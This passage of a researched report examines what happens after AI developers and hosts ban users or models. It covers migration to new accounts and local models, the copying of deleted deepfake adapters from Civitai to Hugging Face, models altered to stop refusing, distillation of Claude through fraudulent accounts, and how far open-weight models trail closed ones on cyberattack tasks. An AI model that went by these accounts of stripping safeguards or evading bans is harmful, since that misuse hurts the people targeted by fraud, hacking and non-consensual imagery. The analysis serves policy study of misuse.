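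That is evidence against the idea that serious offenders have already left monitored models behind, but it is limited, because someone can run an existing open-weight model without building one. Google's observations also date from the end of 2025, before Zhipu and others released stronger open-weight models. 10a Labs counted thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, so there is clearly some demand for models that never refuse. But we can't tell from downloads how many of the people using them had ever lost an account elsewhere.

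### Why nobody can calculate a migration rate

For a banned subreddit, researchers could count the active members before the ban and see how many became active on the new site. The equivalent rate for AI would be the share of banned people who continue their misuse elsewhere, but neither the number of people banned nor the number who continue is available.

Developers count banned accounts, so the Bangladeshi case alone would add 29 to the total for one person. Closing a reseller's account adds only one, though a dozen people can lose access. It is unclear how common each situation is, so the number of banned accounts could be higher or lower than the number of people affected.

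Finding out what banned people do next is harder still, because a developer can read their requests only if they return to its models. Investigators can sometimes follow an influence operation because its output is public. The X accounts of a Chinese propaganda network, for instance, kept posting after OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that the website of the dubious think tank OpenAI exposed in August was still online two days later. Someone had corrected the author's name on one of its copied articles.

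Neither example shows that the operators had found another model, because they could have been publishing material they had already prepared or writing it by hand. A fraudster who sends private messages leaves even less evidence for outsiders to follow.

The published cases are also a poor sample. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Someone who gives up after losing an account would never appear in such a report, and neither would most people who switch to a model on their own computer.

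The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could distort estimates of where banned people go. In this example, 1,000 people are banned, and investigators are much more likely to notice those who return to the same developer.

| What banned people do | Number who do it | Share whom investigators find | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give up** | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| **Open a new account with the same developer** | 200 | 40% | 80 |
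| **Use a rival's closed model** | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| **Use stolen keys or a reseller** | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| **Run an open-weight model locally** | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | 106 |

Someone who read about all 106 people found would conclude that 75% of banned users open a new account with the same developer, when the true figure is 20%. They would also conclude that about 1% switch to local models, instead of 10%, and that nobody gives up. Researchers could correct for the real chances of detection if they knew them, but nobody has measured them.

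Developers may therefore report many covert returns partly because these are what they are able to see. Their reports prove that banned users can return, sometimes within days, and that some capable people prefer this to the alternatives, but they cannot show that most banned users return or that few use local models.

Many people use several models from the start, which also makes it hard to tell where they go after a ban. A Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to play thousands of invented people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users in two weeks. A smaller model from another developer suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model produced pictures. If the company had moved Claude's work to one of its other suppliers after Anthropic banned the company, an investigator at that supplier might have mistaken this existing customer for a new one.

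People sometimes explore or use a second model before they are banned from the first. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-speaking users who wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. A Chinese defence researcher whom Anthropic banned had already connected targeting software built with Claude to a model on an internal network. In both cases the ban might have increased use of the other model, but that model was already part of the plan.

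Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that when threat actors use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one model, Axios reported. Such partial evidence can still be useful. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), the reports that Russian operatives wrote for their bosses with ChatGPT provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But seeing only part of an operation makes it hard to work out how much of its activity has moved from one model to another.

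### What a study of 832 banned accounts measured

The largest published analysis of banned AI accounts has the same gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. Anthropic banned more than 1,700 times as many accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025 alone, although many of those had nothing to do with hacking.

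For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of cyberattack techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. About 69% of the users sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used Claude to move through a network they had already entered.

The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that a worrying case would still score highly if, for example, nobody had identified a victim. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not whether an attack will succeed.

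The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping people carry out more dangerous operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The bans might also have contributed. If casual offenders gave up after losing an account and persistent ones came back, the remaining users would look more dangerous even if no individual had changed. Similarly, the average member of r/The_Donald seemed to become more active because casual members stayed behind when the community moved.

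The study cannot test this because it covers what people did before Anthropic banned them. It does not report how many of the 832 accounts belonged to people with an earlier ban, how many of their owners later returned, or which other models they used. The first two figures would be the easiest for Anthropic to add, since it already looks for links between new accounts and old ones, and they would give a minimum rate of return to Claude. To learn how many people moved to a rival, Anthropic would have to compare records with other developers from before and after each ban, to exclude people who already used both models. Even then, it could not tell people who switched to a model on their own computer from those who had stopped.

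## What changes when the banned thing is a model that can be copied

Outsiders can rarely find out what someone did after a developer closed their account, but when a host removes a model, they can at least look for the same file on other sites. The best-documented case began in May 2025, when Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. It is also the closest AI equivalent to the migrations from Reddit, because Civitai's users organised a move elsewhere, as the moderators of r/The_Donald had done.

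### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai attributed its ban on real people content to pressure from payment processors and to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Its users had long shared models of actresses, singers and internet personalities, which other people used to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. 404 Media expected the ban to hamper this significantly, "at least temporarily".

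Most of these models were adapters, which are small files of extra parameters that make a full image generator draw one particular person. The generator supplies the ability to produce a realistic picture. Because adapters are much smaller than full models, a few volunteers can copy thousands of them.

Users began organising on Discord earlier that month, after Civitai indicated that its payment processors would force changes. The effort sped up when Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before removing their models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face by July. The Discord channel had hundreds of members, who were still finding deleted models and uploading them.

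The copies on Hugging Face had uninformative names and pages that did not make their purpose obvious, so a visitor could not find them by searching for a celebrity. The organisers built a separate website that described each deleted model, showed sample pictures and linked to the copy. Civitai had both hosted and described the models, but after the move, people who wanted to use them had to know about the separate website.

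Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and more than a week later the models were still available. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that just a few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and that one of them mentioned the archive project in its profile. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors, yet one model produced sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. That model had been on the site for almost five months, so it must have predated Civitai's ban, and the ban therefore does not explain everything Transformer found.

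Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the accounts responsible. A spokesperson invited people to report content that broke the rules and said the team was always working to identify it, but did not say whether the company searched for such models itself. Banning a few prolific accounts would have taken Hugging Face very little effort and might have slowed the copying, though it could not have undone it.

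### What remained a year later

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that Hugging Face was still hosting tools for making fake nude images of particular people, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. A month earlier, Kamachee and colleagues had searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often signal models for sexual abuse, and found more than 29,000 results. The words are only suggestive, so many of those models may have other uses. But a large share of the results came from Civitai, which shows that it still hosted many sexual image generators after it banned the likenesses of real people.

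By then, making a fake nude of someone no longer required a model of that person, because image-editing models could alter a photograph of anyone. In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for the watchdog AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Hugging Face "Spaces", pages where visitors can run a model in their browser. They used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. They found that only 3% checked the output for explicit content and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. They also asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did.

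To find out what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request but returned an error message instead of a picture. Over a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people.

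Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a minimum for such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. The figure is a share of requests, though, and someone who got an error might have reworded the same request several times. Bouchaud and Semenzin also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the small share of recognisable faces suggests that counting celebrity models misses most of the demand. Hugging Face could have deleted every model from the Civitai archive without affecting someone who wanted to make a fake nude of a classmate.

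After these findings, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face's chief executive a letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hassan noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted. The company had also reportedly said that it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform, and Hassan asked whether it had tried. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloaded files, because it can switch off a Space running on its own service. For people who use Spaces, it is an inference host as well as a model host.

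### What the model counts leave out

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024, before the ban. They found 34,439, with a total of 14.9 million downloads. Some of the "celebrities" were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers estimated how many of these models depicted women using a separate sample of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face. The sample covered models based on two popular families of image generators and left out those with few downloads. The researchers judged each model by its name and description. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Almost 1,900 of the 2,080 were on Civitai and only 197 were on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face was a minor source of such models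 before Civitai's users moved their collection there.

The available counts of models found on Hugging Face and models that had been on Civitai cover different things, so dividing the first by the second would not give a meaningful ratio.

| Number of models | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **34,439** | Models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity" | December 2024 |
| **At least 50,000** | Models of real people that Civitai deleted | After the May 2025 ban |
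| **More than 5,000** | Deleted Civitai models that a reporter found on Hugging Face | July 2025 |

The last number is about 15% of the first and 10% of the second, but neither percentage is a survival rate. The count of 34,439 is too early, because people were adding almost 2,400 such models a month by December 2024 and at that pace would have added about 12,000 more before the ban. Some models of real people probably lacked the "Celebrity" tag, which would help explain why Civitai deleted so many.

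The figure of 5,000 is a minimum. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had compiled a list of the deleted models, and the 404 Media reporter looked them up on the archive's website. This method could find only listed models that the organisers had indexed and someone had already put on Hugging Face. It missed copies on other sites and on people's own computers.

Hawkins and colleagues' totals give an average of more than 430 downloads per model, so private copies were probably very common. Some people will have deleted their copies or downloaded the same file twice, but few widely used models can have disappeared completely.

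The 100 most popular models made up 0.3% of the celebrity models but accounted for almost 10% of the downloads. A tenth of the files could therefore satisfy much more than a tenth of the demand if the organisers saved popular models first, but might satisfy less if they saved whatever they happened to have.

It is also unclear what it means for a deleted model to "survive." Copies of most deleted models probably still exist somewhere, but fewer are available to a stranger who knows where to look. The harm depends on how many images people make with the models, and no one can count images made on private computers. When r/The_Donald moved, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could at least count posts on the new site.

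### How copying breaks the comparison

Like a community migration, the move from Civitai had a deadline, volunteer organisers and a chosen destination. But the organisers were moving files, which changes what a ban can achieve.

A copied file works exactly as well as the original. When r/Incels moved, it lost most of its daily users, and those who remained had fewer people to talk to. An adapter moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, by contrast, produces the same pictures even if only one person ever downloads it. It still requires a suitable image generator, so it is less self-sufficient than a full model. The archive's website could identify deleted models by their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents and are the same for every exact copy. A host could use these hashes to block files that another host has banned, although even a trivial change to a file gives it a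 new hash.

A model also works without a community or an audience, although a community makes it easier to use. Kamachee and colleagues describe how misuse of the first Stable Diffusion models centred on celebrities until volunteers built software that let people personalise the models with a few photographs. Civitai's users shared instructions and recommended settings along with the models. A ban that scatters such a community may therefore slow the development of new tools and put off beginners, even if every file survives. The Reddit findings probably apply best to copied models in this respect.

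Someone with a copy of a model can improve it by fine-tuning, and others can build on the result without the original developer's help. Kamachee and colleagues attribute much of the misuse of open-weight image models to these modified versions. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters with its tools in 2024. People can also replace a modified model they have lost. Hawkins and colleagues found that some creators had used as few as 20 pictures of their subject, and that the training could take less than an hour. But these improvements are narrow, and an old model with many adapters may still be well behind a new one.

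A copied model can also reach people who were never banned. The members of Civitai's archive project put their copies on Hugging Face, where any visitor could download them. Most users may not even need the files, because a few people with the files and the necessary skills can serve a very large public through websites. Kamachee and colleagues cite research by the company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of fake intimate images had attracted more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

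Because models can be copied, the number of people who move is a poor guide to the effect of a ban. Before the ban, 2,804 people had uploaded all 34,439 celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. If nine out of ten had given up when Civitai changed its rules, the remaining 280 could still have copied everyone else's models to another host. On Reddit, by contrast, a few dedicated members who kept posting could not replace the thousands who had stopped.

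Finally, nobody can recall the copies. Correcting a mistake made earlier in a model's development doesn't fix existing copies either. In August 2024, LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge collection of web images for training AI, released a version of it without known images of child sexual abuse. But developers had already trained widely used models on the original, and the cleanup did not change those models.

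The risk is greatest for models with dangerous general abilities. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) argues that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and that releasing one could therefore be catastrophically irreversible. A host or government can still close a website or shut down a Space that uses such a model, and users who depended on that service would lose access even though the model's files still exist.

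### The trade in altered models

Models that no longer refuse harmful requests have become much more common. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July but included models under several other labels, so the number may not have grown since May. Both figures count listings, and 10a Labs' survey suggests that many of these repackage the same model.

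The increase came after people released free software that made such changes much easier. This weakens the case for relying on hosts to remove altered models, since a determined person can download an ordinary open-weight model, which hosts have little reason to ban, and alter it privately. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models to everyone was a different matter. Many people who would never alter a model themselves would presumably download a ready-made one.

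The evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, a person who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for software that removes safeguards. Neither report says whether these people had lost access to another model.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, was more worried that some altered models cheerfully encourage violent plans. A model that praises every idea might affect an isolated person in somewhat the same way as a crowd that rewards extreme behaviour. So far this concern is based on demonstrations, not on measurements of what happens to users over time.

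Altered models also have legitimate uses. Police can use one to simulate a terrorist plot, and security researchers can use one to reproduce an attack that an ordinary model would refuse to discuss. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that altered models could also help catch criminals. The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards compared AI models to search engines and objected to a few companies deciding what others could ask. The developer was preparing to keep the tool available if hosts such as Hugging Face began removing altered models.

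Some inference hosts sell access to altered models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* (2026) describes one such service, which people can use through a web browser or connect to their own software. The service's co-founder argues that defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Some cybersecurity companies find such models useful for testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Critics expect people to use the service to cause harm.

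The defence is reasonable for professional testers, but it would be more convincing if the company checked that its customers were testers. It had no robust identity checks at launch, though it offered controls that customers could choose to apply to themselves and was working on ways to prevent violence. Because the company hosted the model, it could still monitor its customers and close their accounts.

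Hugging Face has not made clear which altered models it allows. Its rules prohibit models designed to break into computer systems or write malicious code, but a model that never refuses can do many other things. In early October 2026 it removed an altered model whose name advertised its use in cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had other altered models on the site, and that other people's models openly advertised similar uses. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently. If it judges models mainly by their names, uploaders can choose blander names, as the people who saved Civitai's models did.

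Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether hosts should allow altered models. A ban would inconvenience legitimate researchers and would not stop skilled attackers, but it could keep the models from people who would not bother to look elsewhere.

### How release decisions shaped video abuse

Decisions made before release can affect far more people than a later ban. Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released one of them, DALL-E 2, in April as a closed model. The company had removed sexual images from the training data, and it screened requests and suspended suspicious users. Some people still generated sexual images with DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it on a large scale to make such images of particular individuals.

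The first versions of Stable Diffusion followed in August. Their training data included sexual images, and anyone who downloaded them could switch off the filter they came with. Modified versions became some of the main tools for creating sexual images of people without their consent. OpenAI had both filtered its data and kept its model closed, so the comparison cannot show which decision mattered more, but it suggests that together they made a large difference to what people could easily do.

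Kamachee and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in video generation. In October 2025 they identified ten families of open-weight video models that people often downloaded from Hugging Face. Using Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models, they compared each family's share of search results for sexual material with its share for other material. A family with a larger share of the sexual results was more popular for that purpose than its general popularity would explain.

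Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI, together accounted for 86% of the results in sexual forums on Reddit, compared with 40% in ordinary forums about AI images and video. On Civitai and the archive, Wan accounted for 62% of the sexual models and 41% of the rest.

The pattern was less consistent for other developers. Wan was the only family with a larger share of sexual material on all three measures, and its lead in videos on Civitai was small, at 94% compared with 91%. Stable Video Diffusion was over-represented on Reddit but not among the models on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues also single out two other families, each over-represented on only one measure. A few developers' models seem to have dominated the field, but the evidence that they were especially attractive for sexual material is strong only for Wan.

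These searches also covered sexual material of all kinds, including videos of invented people and consenting adults. Kamachee and colleagues assume that people use the same models for abuse as for other sexual videos. This is plausible because the tasks are nearly the same, but the percentages do not measure abuse directly.

Alibaba said it filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, but gave hardly any detail. None of the ten developers reported testing whether fine-tuning could restore or add sexual abilities, and only one replied when Kamachee and colleagues asked for more information. So it is hard to tell whether Alibaba's filter was weak or whether other people added the missing abilities later.

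Developers may be able to make that second step harder. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that kept image models from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 steps of further training but still let them learn from harmless pictures. Someone with enough time and skill could probably get past this barrier, but many people who download ready-made models would not. Developers have to add the barrier before they release the weights.

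### Copying a model through its answers

Even a closed model can be copied, though less exactly, through distillation. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when competitors do it secretly and at scale, using fraudulent accounts to get around its ban on customers in China.

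The largest campaign Anthropic has measured involved accounts linked to Alibaba. Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. The campaign was more than nine times as large as the combined total Anthropic had earlier reported for three other Chinese laboratories.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, concentrating on programming and long tasks that use software tools, and used the results to help train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) noted that three US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week that Anthropic published these figures. The number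 of exchanges reflects how much effort the campaign involved, but not how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude. Alibaba was already a capable developer and would have improved its models anyway.

Someone with a model's weights can run it immediately. Alibaba, which distilled Claude, got only a large collection of Claude's answers and had to use them to train a different model that may have learned some skills well and others badly. Distillation takes expertise and a great deal of computing power, so it is not realistic for an individual who has lost a Claude account. Individuals can use the resulting model if the company publishes its weights, as Alibaba has often done with Qwen.

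The copier also needs continued access. Anthropic can interrupt the collection of new answers by closing accounts, even if the copier soon replaces them. It can also make the answers less useful, and Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing the full text. A developer that has published its model's weights has no comparable way to interfere with people who already have them.

Someone who alters an open-weight model starts with the developer's safeguards and has to remove them. But Anthropic warns that a company that distils Claude does not get Claude's safeguards, so the new model will have only those the company adds. Anthropic also found in experiments that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers it learned from contained little about those subjects, because it had become better at reasoning in general. Developers therefore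 have reason to worry about collections of answers that seem harmless.

Account bans cannot reach every company that benefits from this copying. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. Apps and resellers had recorded these conversations, often without their users' knowledge. Anthropic could close a reseller's accounts to prevent further recording, but SenseTime would still have the conversations it had bought.

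## How much users and agents lose by switching models

Most people who lose access to a closed model have no copy of it, so they have to switch to a different one. Banned Twitter users who moved to Gab lost most of their audience, but someone banned from Claude loses capability instead. How much they lose depends on how much less capable the replacement model is, which varies a great deal from one kind of work to another.

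### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They find the first closed model that did as well as a given open-weight model on the same tests, then count the time between the two releases. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

A short lag can hide a large difference in ability. On the index of hard benchmarks used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. Fable 5 scored 60. For someone who had just lost Fable 5, the nine-point difference mattered more than the 3.4-month lag. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public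 ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The most useful comparison for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. But the newest closed models made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

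The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of work. The table gives some of the percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Opus 4.8 was on general sale at the time, while Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced school mathematics (OTIS-AIME)** | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
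| **Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond)** | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| **Fixing reported faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified)** | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| **Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench)** | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| **Turning known browser flaws into attacks (ExploitBench)** | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

A person who mainly asks questions would lose almost nothing by switching to GLM-5.2, while a person who develops attacks would lose a lot, at least judging by test scores. The first two tests are now too easy to distinguish current models, so the gap may be larger on harder questions.

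Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so finishing the attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

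The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly suggests that the best closed models' advantage lies less in knowing about security than in staying reliable through a long operation. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 60% of attempts, and one that is right 97% of the time in about 22%.

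By October the best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which trailed the closed frontier in cyber ability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this does not mean the gap had widened since July. GLM-5.3 could still do harm despite trailing. Epoch AI also found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

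These comparisons probably overstate what a banned attacker loses. CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure their maximum capability, but ordinary customers never get that version. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten trials of attack development. For this kind of work, a weaker model that complies, even unmodified, may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The capability gap matters most to people who were getting real help from the closed model, either because its safeguards had missed them or because each of their requests looked innocent.

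### What a strong open model costs to run

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a personal computer. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 compressed to one byte per parameter on rented Nvidia data-centre chips (H200s, B200s and B300s). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the news site Forkast (2026). At one byte each, the parameters alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of twenty H200s.

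Most people would therefore pay an inference host, and this is cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same job, AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 $12.50.

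Users who want to avoid monitoring have to give up more capability. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. So a banned user can rent an open model that is some months behind and accept that the host may monitor them, or run a smaller, weaker one at home. A criminal group with money can avoid this choice by renting or buying its own servers, though it still needs someone who can run them.

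Most customers did not switch models in 2025 for a lower price alone. Between May and September, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well, according to research cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that many users would pay extra for a model that was clearly better or that they trusted more. Users apparently valued the difference in performance highly, although habit and the trouble of switching may also have played a part.

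### Moving an agent to another model

An operator who loses access to a model keeps the rest of the agent, which is software that stores the instructions, credentials and notes from earlier work. At each step, this software sends the model a description of the task so far, the model returns the next action, and the software carries it out and sends back the result. The model does not need to store anything between steps, so the operator can connect a different one, with a new key and address, and give it the same notes.

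Anyone can download this kind of software. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger started as a hobby project. OpenCode is an open alternative to Anthropic's Claude Code that works with models from many companies. Two other coding agents, Cline and Kilo Code, supported GLM-5.2 the day it came out, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post on the aftermath of the Fable 5 shutdown.

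Restrictions on OpenClaw in early 2026 show that an account ban does little to the agent itself. Many people had connected OpenClaw to a flat-rate subscription to Claude or Google's Gemini. Busy agents can use millions of tokens in an afternoon, far more than the companies had priced for. In February, PCWorld's *What's behind the OpenClaw ban wave* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google were banning accounts for this, often without warning. According to a later message in a Google forum thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, Google was automatically restoring all affected accounts.

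Anthropic then switched from bans to charges. It told subscribers that from 4 April their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw, but that they could pay separately for its usage, according to an email copied in the Hacker News post *Tell HN*. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) attributes the change to unsustainable demand. Customers who paid by the token through the API were unaffected, according to heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*. In May Anthropic added a monthly credit for such tools, while OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of its own coding agent, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

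None of these restrictions deleted anyone's agent. One person banned by Google wrote that OpenClaw still worked with their Anthropic and OpenAI accounts. Another complained in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* that Google was driving customers away while the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and MiniMax advertised that their models worked with OpenClaw. Nobody has published a count of how many people changed models and how many paid more. Most of these users were paying customers with a billing dispute, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people banned for causing harm would act.

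Switching models takes more work in complicated systems. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes developers made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model their software used. Simple applications, which only send the model a prompt, needed a median of 6 new lines of code. Agents needed 63, and applications built on a fine-tuned model needed 693, because fine-tuning does not carry over to a new model. Even 63 lines is a small job for a programmer, and an AI coding tool can write much of it.

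Kim also found that an estimated 82% of the changes came after the old model had shut down, and the median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Where developers named the replacement, only 8% moved to a different company, and another 16% added a second company alongside the first. Developers could not stay with the same company after an account ban, which removes access to all of its models at once. Kim could count only software that somebody repaired, so the figures leave out abandoned projects.

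Unlike the organisers of r/The_Donald's move, an agent's operator can transfer everything except the model in an afternoon. But the agent may not do the same work afterwards, because open models still lag most on long tasks.

### What users did when Fable 5 disappeared

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best available test of how ordinary users respond to losing a model, because everyone lost access at once. Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026 and received the US government's directive on 12 June. According to Anthropic, the directive did not include details of the security concern behind it. The company later said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable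 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, so *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) could examine what developers lost when they had to go back to a weaker one. The study followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 in Claude Code during the three days it was available and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

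Claude Code can label a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) with the model that helped write it. Of the Fable users' labelled pull requests, 82% listed Fable 5 before the shutdown, and 75% listed Opus 4.8 during it. These percentages exclude work done with other companies' models, so they can't show how many developers left Anthropic, but they suggest that those who stayed mostly switched to the nearest substitute.

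Hua then measured whether their work suffered. The share of pull requests that developers merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, after allowing for changes in the comparison group. The uncertainty ranged from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the model's availability may have had no effect. The Fable users opened about as many pull requests during the shutdown (5.0 a day) as before the model's release (4.8) and after the shutdown (5.2).

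This measure is rather insensitive. More than 90% of the pull requests were merged, and in a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the merges were made by the person who proposed the change. A developer might have spent longer correcting Opus 4.8's work and still merged it within a week. Most people also had Fable 5 for only three days, which gave them little time to try it on harder work than they had given its predecessors.

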